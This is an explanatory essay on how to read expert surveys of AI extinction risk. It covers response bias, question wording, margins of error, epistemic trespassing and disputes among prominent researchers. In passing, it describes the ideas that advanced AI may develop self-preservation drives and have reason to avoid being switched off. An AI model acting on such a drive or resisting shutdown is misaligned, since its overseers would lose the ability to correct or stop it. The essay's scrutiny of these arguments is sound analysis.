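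Wording made an even bigger difference to predictions about timing. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047. The date was 2116 for every *occupation*, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098.

Some of the forecasts also look wrong already. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as those that carry million-dollar Millennium Prizes. The wave of AI results in 2026 came more than 20 years sooner. Working in AI therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can foresee where it is going, though underestimating its progress in mathematics doesn't show that the respondents' estimates of extinction risk were too high or too low.

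Other answers from 2023 give a better idea of what respondents think of the warnings. About 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 54% said that getting AI to do what people want, rather than exactly what they ask for, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Most respondents did not think this problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

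A researcher can believe at the same time that the public is confused about AI, that the danger is real, and that other work matters at least as much. Many respondents seem to accept some chance that the first four of the warning's five parts are true, but not the fifth, that the danger deserves priority. Results from the 2024 round also suggest this. In that round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which AI Impacts defined broadly, but only 34% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% chose faster progress.

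### The people who never replied

Surveys can mislead when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, an error called non-response bias. A reader called Lilly raised this in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary on an online forum. She wrote that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently from those who did.

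When few researchers reply, a survey leaves a wide range of possible results for the whole group. Suppose 15% of the researchers on a list reply, and half of those, or 7.5% of the list, put the risk at 5% or more. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the researchers who didn't reply agree with them, to 92.5%, if all of them do. For the 2024 round, in which about 10% replied and 51% of those put the risk at 10% or more, the range is 5% to 95%.

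Few people would take either extreme seriously, and it helps to work out what each possible answer would require. In the next table, "concerned" means giving the danger a probability of 5% or more.

| True share of concerned researchers | Concerned researchers who replied | Other researchers who replied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5% | 100% | 8% |
| 10% | 75% | 8% |
| 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
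| 75% | 10% | 30% |
| 92.5% | 8% | 100% |

If half of a survey's respondents are concerned but only a tenth of the field is, concerned researchers must have been nine times as likely to reply as everyone else. If they were only twice as likely to reply, a third of the field is concerned. The dispute about non-response is about how much more likely concerned researchers could be to reply.

The effect of self-selection can be very large when people choose to take part because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard University about the danger of AI. Before the event began, their mean answer to a question about extinction was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more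 than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a lot of it.

In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace argues that nothing similar happened to her survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and extinction came up only on the third. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end. She calculates that even if all the missing people had been the least worried, the median on the extinction questions would still have been 5%.

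This rules out the idea that many unconcerned researchers started the survey and gave up in disgust. It is much weaker evidence about the 85% who didn't take part, and for them the vague invitation matters more. Some people may have recognised Grace's name or her group. In 2022 she sent invitations with several combinations of institutional logos, including that of an institute well known for its warnings about AI, and the reply rate before reminders was 8% or 9% for each combination. She says this was not a careful experiment.

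Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people also had a median of 5%. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to warn others about it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal, so committed campaigners could not have produced the result by themselves.

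This does less to answer the opposite worry, that people who think the whole subject is nonsense don't respond. Grace accepts that some stay away for this reason. A very small informal poll suggested to her that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it is, these people make up 8.5% of everyone on the list. Suppose they would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. Then the survey would show 50% of researchers answering 5% or more when the true share was about 46%, an error that would hardly change the overall result.

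AI Impacts also compared response rates and answers across groups of researchers. Women replied about two thirds as often as the average and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of the danger. The low response rates of these two groups bias the results in opposite directions, and neither bias looks large.

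This evidence makes it very hard to believe that the true share of concerned researchers is as low as a tenth. It could be a third, because nobody can rule out that concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply. AI Impacts could narrow the range by paying a random group of non-respondents much more than the usual $50 to answer and comparing the results, an idea Grace mentions.

Including answers from people who had barely thought about the subject makes the survey more believable as a record of opinion but less believable as a guide to the danger, since those answers are close to guesses. Grace replies that people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. But people who already find a danger alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so this doesn't show that thought leads to concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential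 Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at how familiar AI experts are with the concepts behind the warnings.

### Why some researchers object to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the scientific society AAAI, which convened the 2009 panel, read the 2023 survey's questions and refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

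This criticism is fair for the questions that contain the assumption, but the three extinction questions don't contain it. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 0% to those. The question about extremely bad outcomes does contain the assumption, and its mean was the lowest of the four, so the assumption doesn't seem to have produced the high figures.

Dietterich's other complaint is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and AI Impacts doesn't require them to justify their figures. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions on extinction don't specify how it would happen. An answer of 5% could come from someone who expects powerful AI soon but trusts engineers to control it, or from someone who thinks control is hopeless but expects powerful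 AI to be centuries away. Asking respondents for a probability at each step, as Carlsmith did for himself, would separate these people, but it would also make the survey longer, and fewer people would finish it.

Grace defends her survey as having a more modest purpose, which is to show that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk. It can do this even if the respondents are poor forecasters. People have often said that nobody in the field is worried, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Grace doesn't claim that the figures are reliable, and she would rather people treat them as a reason to do more careful research than act on the exact numbers.

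Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the list of invitees for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Adding them would bring in more people who study present harms, which might change the answers. She was invited herself but ignored the email, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do more work. This kind of non-response is less worrying, because having too much email has little to do with a person's opinion of extinction, but she suspects that it still skews the sample towards junior researchers.

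Some researchers also suspect that AI Impacts' funding influenced the survey questions. The organization has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something", and noted that she had written an essay collecting arguments against the idea that AI will destroy humanity. In her later reply to critics, she added that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Most of what she raises specifically for the survey goes to respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce more.

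It is not entirely reassuring that these surveys are easy to fund, since the reason may be that funders who worry about extinction like to see them. This probably affects which surveys exist more than how researchers answer. AI Impacts publishes all its questions, so anyone who suspects slanted wording can check, as Dietterich did.

### Five percent or one in twenty million

People also may not mean the small percentages they give in surveys. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimate in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of almost a million. A full millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

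There are at least two possible reasons. A request for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, where 1% already feels like almost nothing, while someone who fills in the X can write as many zeros as they like. The lightning example also gives people a scale, and human extinction may seem to belong at the rare end of it. The graduates who gave the tiny figures had both the new format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more.

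AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey. A researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant a tiny chance. Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect, and AI researchers are more used to numbers than most college graduates.

These are good replies if people have a tiny number in mind and round it badly. They are weaker if people have no number in mind until the question suggests one. In that case, simply asking for a percentage may produce an answer that is too high, listing freak accidents may produce one that is too low, and neither group is reporting a settled belief. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to a random half of its next respondents. If their median fell from 10% to 3%, little would change,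 but if it fell to one in a million, the survey's figures would lose most of their value even as a record of opinion.

### What worries researchers most

The UCL team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?", then read 3,718 answers and labelled them by topic. Karanam reports the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the title's question in the subtitle, "Our survey suggests not". Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

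The figures don't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction. Privacy came up in 4.0% of answers, inequality in 3.8% and damage to the environment in 1.3%, but that doesn't mean researchers are unconcerned about all of these. Researchers could name any worry they liked, so their answers varied widely, and even the most common worry came from only about one in ten. Related fears also had separate labels. Another 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI under control and in line with human values, and 1.0% were about people losing their power to act. An answer could carry more than one label, so between 4% and 8.4% of researchers mentioned extinction or at least one of these two related fears.

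A researcher may be almost certain that fake videos will disrupt elections and think there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity, yet name the fake videos as her main worry because she expects to see them next year. The Expert Survey found this pattern among its respondents. In the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% thought so about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same survey's median estimate for the chance of extinction or similar was 10%.

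Suppose the two surveys reached similar people, half of whom would put the danger at 5% or more. At most 8.4% of the UCL respondents mentioned anything related to it, so at least 83% of that half named a different worry. That is a little strange, because a 5% chance of losing everyone alive is worse than almost anything else on the list. They may think that the danger is distant or that nobody can do much about it. Or they may not take their own 5% estimate as seriously as they take the problem of fake videos.

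The UCL survey also has a bigger non-response problem. Only about 4% of the people it contacted replied, according to AI Impacts, so without further assumptions, the share of everyone contacted who would name existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. AI Impacts also says that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no effort to reduce non-response bias. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, but the low reply rate matters regardless of who points it out.

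### What a sample of 103 can't support

In October 2026 Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* breaks this down into nearly 40% who wanted to slow down and 15.7% who wanted a temporary halt.

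Even a perfectly random sample of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual margin of error, which covers the true figure in about 95% of random samples, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of people. With 55% and 103 people, the margin is almost 10 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, and the poll can't show that more than half of AI researchers want to slow down or stop. If the sample were split into two equal groups, say academics and company employees, the margin for each would be about 14 points, and most differences between them would be too small to distinguish from chance.

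Small percentages in such a poll represent only a few people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9% of respondents (six people) believe that AI far better than the best human experts across many fields already exists. It also reports that 7.8% (eight people) found it not at all plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but the true share could easily be 4% or 15%.

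Alliancy's report opens with the finding that nearly two thirds of the researchers consider a major risk from AI plausible. That figure combines the 30.4% who said "very plausible" with the 33.3% who said "somewhat plausible", and a person who puts the chance at 2% might call it somewhat plausible. A major risk also need not mean extinction. In the same poll, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

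A larger sample reduces the margin of error but does not correct for non-response. For the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions in the 2024 Expert Survey, the margin is about 2.5 points. That margin measures only the chance variation in a random sample of that size, and it would be just as small if every unconcerned researcher had ignored the invitation.

### Reading a survey headline

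- Find out what outcome the respondents were estimating. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years. Catastrophic meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses on that scale.
- Check whether the figure is a median, a mean or a share of people. "Half of researchers give at least 10%" is a very different statement from "researchers see a 50% chance".
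- Divide the number of answers by the number of invitations. If nobody has published the number of invitations, treat the result as the opinion of the people who answered.
- Look at who was on the list. A survey of AI safety leaders tells you what AI safety leaders think, and a poll of the public tells you what the public thinks.
- Read the exact question and whatever came just before it, especially any examples.
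- Look for the people who refused to give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the end of humanity before 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.
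- Check when people gave their answers, which may be long before the headline. The 2024 Expert Survey was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it.

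## Whose credentials count

In a survey, a doctoral student's guess counts as much as the considered view of someone who invented the field's methods. Most people would give the inventor more weight, and they should on questions about how those methods work. But whether AI will end humanity also depends on governments, companies, weapons and machines that nobody has built yet, and no degree or award makes someone an expert in all of these.

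### What a credential is evidence of

A major award, like a doctorate, records the agreement of other specialists, here that a person's past work was important. Grundmann points out that such honours mostly reflect past skill, and that even a real expert can hold opinions that don't come from their expertise. His example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

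Unlike Duesberg, who was talking about viruses, Linus Pauling made claims outside his field. He won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies and found that they couldn't. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling to introduce the error of experts passing judgement on a field where they lack competence. Like Grundmann, he ties expertise to evidence and the skill to interpret it, and Pauling's chemistry prize didn't guarantee that he had either in medicine.

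Some questions need evidence or skills from several fields at once, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized". Working out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction is at least as hybridized, so nearly everyone with a confident answer is trespassing, including people who are confident that it won't. Ballantyne objects to experts being sure of their answers to such questions, but not to their investigating them.

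He considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to teach. This is true of astrology, but a person usually has to know a field quite well before dismissing it. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why informed people are still arguing. The third, which he expects to hear most often, is that the trespasser's skills carry over.

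Psychologists have tested how well skills carry over to new tasks. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, schoolboys fired air guns at a target under water. Those who had first heard how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, but the new task was very similar to the old one. Brazilian children who did sums easily while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. Ballantyne concludes that the less a new situation resembles the old one, the less we should expect skill to carry over.

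Building AI and forecasting its long-run effects are very different skills. An engineer who tries a new training method soon finds out whether it worked, and improves by doing this hundreds of times. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting what happens after people build machines more capable than themselves. AI researchers even underestimated how fast their own systems would improve at mathematics, a question much closer to their daily work.

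### Doing the work and understanding it

People may deserve a hearing on AI risk whether or not they build AI. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, enough skill to add to a field, from interactional expertise, enough understanding to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. A review in American Scientist describes interactional expertise as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".

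Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists had to decide how to manage the sheep there. The local farmers knew how the sheep behaved and where rainwater went, and had long experience of grazing animals near a nuclear plant. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans think the farmers were contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the scientists. They also think that scientists outside their own specialism have no more authority than any other citizen, so by this standard a chemist's signature adds very little weight to a letter about AI.

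In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) make the bolder claim that someone who learns a field purely by talking with its practitioners can judge technical matters as well as they can. Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, who directed the project, over whether the physicists understood the noise in their small prototype well enough to build the full-sized detectors. Collins got his argument from a disaffected scientist on the project. He could keep up with Barish in the discussion, but the detectors later reached the sensitivity Barish had planned for, so being able to argue like a physicist evidently didn't make Collins right.

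Collins and Evans accept that their claim is a conjecture and hard to test. They also warn against treating the term "interactional expert" as a qualification in itself. Calling a philosopher an interactional expert on AI doesn't make her one. Somebody has to check, for instance by having AI researchers question her and seeing whether they can tell her from a colleague.

### Five groups with a claim to be heard

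| Group | What its members know | What they lack for this question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning researchers | How current systems work and where they fail | Practice at predicting events outside the laboratory |
| AI safety researchers | The arguments about control, and how today's models misbehave | A machine of the kind they fear, to test their ideas on |
| Forecasters | How to use base rates and avoid overconfidence | Technical knowledge, and any record on events that happen once |
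| Social scientists | How firms, governments and crowds respond to danger | Experience of a technology that makes plans of its own |
| Historians of technology | How inventions spread, and how earlier alarms turned out | A past case close enough to compare |

Machine-learning researchers are probably the best people to ask whether known methods could produce far more capable systems. Safety researchers have thought hardest about whether anyone could control such systems. Social scientists understand institutions better than either group, and whether people would notice a failure in time and recover from it depends partly on institutions. None of these groups has special authority on whether the danger deserves priority, because that depends partly on values.

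Experts can stay within these limits by making conditional claims, which Ballantyne doesn't count as trespassing. Suppose a safety researcher says there is a 40% chance of catastrophe *if* people build such machines within 30 years, and machine-learning researchers think there is a 50% chance that they will. Together, these estimates imply a 20% chance of catastrophe by that route. A newspaper that reports the 40% without the condition doubles that estimate.

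### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

If the people who dismiss the danger had never encountered the arguments for it, their machine learning credentials would count for less on this question. Field tried to find out whether they had. He emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom replied, and ended up with 111 respondents. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He added around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his own LinkedIn connections, and researchers from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where he was working. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship.

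The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

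Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims. A machine that books flights and one that designs bridges both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither can do its job afterwards. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

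People who knew the term less well were more likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one, though Field calls links of this kind strong. Familiarity is associated with about 5% of the variation in that answer (the square of the correlation). Some comparisons look more striking. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

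A handful of people could have produced much of this. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and the averages Field reports for them fit a group of just seven. They disagreed far more than anyone else that the risks are overstated, by about 1.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Suppose they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, and there was no link at all among everyone else. If they were 8% of those who answered, the correlation would be:

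0.08 × 0.92 × (−1.4) × 2 ≈ −0.21

That is nearly the whole result. It would help to see the figure with the safety researchers left out.

Field thinks some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about the research, as may also be true of the people in Grace's survey who had thought a lot about the subject. Not knowing a term is also weak evidence of not knowing the idea. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most barely knew the technical name for the argument. Among the academics, 44% had never heard of Markov random fields or knew only the name, although these are a standard tool in machine learning.

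In a small experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four passages, chosen at random. One was a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a news story that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. If sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments, Russell's passage should have had more effect than the news story. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so only a large effect would have been visible. Five minutes of reading also gives people much less knowledge than studying the literature would.

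A better test would take machine-learning students who hadn't chosen to study safety, give a random half of them a term's course on it, and ask everyone's opinion before the course and a year later. If worry rose more in the half who took the course, unfamiliarity would explain at least some scepticism. A second group could choose whether to take the same course. If the students who signed up were already more worried than the others, that would show that believers seek out the concepts. Both explanations could easily be true. The course would have to teach the objections too, because a one-sided course would probably win converts even if its claims were false.

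The safety researchers in Field's survey also had a gap in knowledge, as they were somewhat less familiar than the academics with technical machine-learning concepts. Yet they agreed much more strongly that existing methods can produce AI better at research than the best human scientists, scoring 3.57 against the academics' 2.40 on a five-point scale. The academics had the more relevant credentials for that question. AI's results in mathematics since then favour the safety researchers' view, though mathematics is only one part of science.

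### One award, two verdicts

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. By May 2023, Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work because of the direction AI was taking, according to *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023). Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the danger. LeCun described people who warned of severe and imminent risk as professional scaremongers. He also said that those terrified of human-level AI were rarely the ones who build AI models, although Hinton and Bengio had built some of the most important ones.

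Hinton, Bengio and LeCun still disagree widely about the risk. In IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (September 2026), Hinton says that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and Bengio compares the current path to Russian roulette. In 2023, LeCun put the risk below 1%. The three almost certainly know one another's arguments. VentureBeat reported that the dispute hadn't damaged their friendship, and that LeCun had posted a photograph of the three of them to show this.

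A two-to-one split among these three men is weak evidence that the danger is serious. Suppose each man independently has a 60% chance of being right about this. One vote on each side cancels out, and the remaining vote multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, which raises an initial probability of 10% to about 14%. If the award is no evidence of skill at this particular question, each man's chance is 50% and the remaining vote should not change the probability. The three have also known each other for decades, so it is doubtful that their judgments are independent.

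Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, but it doesn't break the tie. GZERO Media notes that he shared the 2024 physics prize with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, the same skill his earlier award recognised. Hinton also doesn't claim authority for his number. He has said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", which is close to LeCun's complaint that the figures are gut feelings.

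The three laureates' agreement would be strong evidence about whether a new model can write a working program or how a training method scales. Their fame is a reason to listen to each of them on extinction, but it settles very little. Bengio has one advantage, because chairing the International AI Safety Report gives him more opportunity to hear from other experts. Ballantyne thinks the remedy for trespassing may be never to do it alone, and Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that a trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. But Bengio's authority as chair doesn't automatically extend to his personal opinions. The report's 2026 edition said that today's deployed systems are not capable of taking control of humanity, which is a much milder statement than his remark about Russian roulette.

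### An expert without a degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he was writing about the danger of misdirected superintelligence 15 years before Hinton left Google. He is also far more certain than Hinton. His book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he means the title literally for any superhuman AI built with present methods.

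By Collins and Evans's standard, Yudkowsky's expertise depends on whether he has relevant experience, as the Cumbrian farmers did, not on whether he has a degree. He has spent more than two decades on arguments about how a very capable machine might behave, longer than almost any professor. But the farmers learned from real sheep and could find out when they were wrong, whereas for most of that time Yudkowsky had no machine of the relevant kind to learn from.

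Collins and Evans separate whether someone is an expert in a field from whether the field is worth listening to. An astrologer may have mastered a difficult craft and still have nothing to contribute to a public decision. Collins and Evans admit they have little to say about how to tell good fields from bad ones, beyond asking whether a newcomer's expertise is continuous with that of the recognised specialists. Much of AI safety now passes that test, since the leading companies employ safety researchers who work on the same models as their colleagues. Yudkowsky's predictions about machines that don't exist yet are less clearly continuous with that work.

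Decorated researchers later came to share Yudkowsky's general worry, which counts in his favour and shows that a person without credentials can find a problem years before credentialed researchers take it seriously. But most of them don't share his near-certainty, so their agreement doesn't support it. Anyone who accepts Hinton's 10% must think Yudkowsky is probably wrong. Yudkowsky's forecasting record is a separate matter, and a better guide than his schooling.

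### When an expert changes sides

Hinton's warning in 2023 made news largely because he had changed his mind. Philosophers have only recently asked what the rest of us should conclude when an expert does this. Woodard's *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* (2025) argues that a change of mind can matter even when the convert gives no new arguments. Somebody who used to agree with you can't have missed the reasons you find convincing. They may have found a mistake in those reasons or come across evidence you haven't seen. Woodard thinks this mainly gives you a reason to re-examine your view, not to adopt the convert's conclusion immediately.

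To carry weight, an expert's change of mind has to be real and made for reasons that bear on the truth. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, likewise looks for signs that the convert responded to evidence and was not biased. He contrasts the physicist Richard Muller with the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb. Muller doubted climate change, then came to accept that it is real and mainly caused by people. Bennington thinks this conversion should probably carry weight. Loeb came to believe that a piece of an alien craft may be in our solar system. His willingness to endure ridicule might suggest that he has good evidence, but a desire for attention could also explain it.

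Hinton looks more like Muller. He was admitting that his life's work might be dangerous, which few people enjoy, and he had little need for more fame. His reason was that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were decades away. On the other hand, he was 75 and retiring, so he risked less by speaking out than a younger researcher would have. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset he hadn't spoken out while he had power at the company, when people were already suffering from discrimination and hate. Her criticism is about his priorities and timing, so even if it is fair, he could still be right about extinction.

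It also matters what Hinton changed his mind about. Woodard follows the philosopher Annette Baier in saying that you can only change your mind if you had already made it up. If Hinton had earlier studied the problem of control and judged it manageable, his reversal is evidence about whether AI can be controlled. But the reason he gave suggests he had mostly thought the machines were too far off to worry about, which would make his reversal evidence about when they will arrive. Bengio has similarly said that researchers expected AI in decades or centuries and that it may now be only a few years away.

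Some invented numbers show how much evidence a pioneer's change of mind might provide. Suppose an unconcerned pioneer of the field has a 10% chance of becoming publicly alarmed if the danger is real, and a 4% chance if it isn't. If we had picked Hinton in advance and watched him, his change of mind would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5. But nobody picked him in advance. If there were 20 such pioneers, all deciding independently, the chance that at least one would become alarmed is 88% if the danger is real and 56% if it isn't, so the news that *some* famous pioneer has changed his mind has a ratio of only about 1.6. Pioneers who stay unconcerned don't make the news, though each is slight evidence that the danger isn't real.

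Several conversions in the same direction would count for more than one, and the best-known ones in AI have been towards alarm. But people may convert in only one direction because it is hard to go back. Woodard retells an ancient story in which someone asked the philosopher Arcesilaus why pupils left every other school for the Epicureans but never left the Epicureans. He answered that a man can become a eunuch but a eunuch can't become a man. Similarly, a scientist who has told the world that it is in danger would find it embarrassing to take that back.

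### When "trust the experts" is a good argument

An appeal to authority is sound when the person has the evidence and skills to answer the specific question, the field has had a way to discover its mistakes, and most other qualified people agree. An appeal to engineers who test AI models and say the models can carry out cyberattacks meets the first two conditions fairly well. An appeal to a Nobel laureate who puts the chance of extinction at 10% does not, nor does an appeal to a Turing Award winner who calls the risk negligible. Both are still reasons to take a view seriously, but weak reasons to adopt a particular estimate.

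Dismissing someone as "not a real expert" is fair only if the critic names what the person lacks and explains why the question requires it. A critic could reasonably say that a philosopher who has never trained a model shouldn't be confident about how fast models will improve, or that an engineer who has never studied governments shouldn't be confident that they will step in. The critic also has to apply the same standard to allies. Anyone who dismisses Hinton's warnings because they stray outside computer science has to dismiss LeCun's reassurances as well.

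In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to define these boundaries. A field can claim a question as its own and complain about trespassers without being good at answering it. Safety researchers could claim the extinction question because they named its concepts, and machine-learning researchers could claim it because they build the machines, but neither reason would show that they can answer it.

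Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about outsiders' ability to judge experts. He thinks checks like Goldman's, such as looking at experts' track records and biases, are the right ones but take expertise to apply to a hard dispute, so a layperson who tries is doing something very like trespassing. In his view, we can use the checks only to extend trust we already have, so they help least when we have no idea whom to trust. He is persuasive about the harder checks, such as whether scientists in a field rely on one another too much. But an outsider can find out what a prize was for, or notice that its winners disagree, without understanding neural networks.

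## How much agreement among experts proves

If 1,000 fairly reliable researchers independently studied the danger of AI and all reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be overwhelming evidence. If 999 of them had just accepted the conclusion of the other one, their agreement would be little more evidence than a single opinion. Agreement among real experts falls between these two cases, and is often much closer to the second than the number of experts suggests.

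### Followers who would agree anyway

The guru whose followers believe whatever he believes is an extreme case, but Goldman proves something that covers milder ones too. When two experts, X and Y, both accept a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by an extra ratio for Y:

extra ratio for Y = P(Y accepts it if true and X accepts it) ÷ P(Y accepts it if false and X accepts it)

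Suppose a senior researcher would warn of a danger 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 3. One of her students repeats everything she says and, like the mechanic who copied a colleague's note, has a ratio of 1. Another student adopts only 40% of her opinions, depending on what interests him that week. If he is just as likely to echo her when she is wrong as when she is right, his ratio is 40 ÷ 40, which is also 1, even though he may look more independent. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An outsider therefore can't conclude that people think for themselves just because they sometimes disagree with their leaders.

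Now suppose a colleague checks the researcher's reasons for mistakes. He would agree with her 80% of the time if the danger were real and 50% if it weren't, so his agreement multiplies the odds of danger by a further 1.6. An outsider who started at 10% should move to 25% after hearing the researcher and to 35% after hearing the colleague. Hearing the students shouldn't change the outsider's estimate. The colleague got the argument from the researcher, but his agreement is still evidence because he might have caught an error that she missed.

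So a small group can outweigh a large one. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't be inclined to think an outsider should believe them, because he assumes creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

### Followers who choose their leaders well

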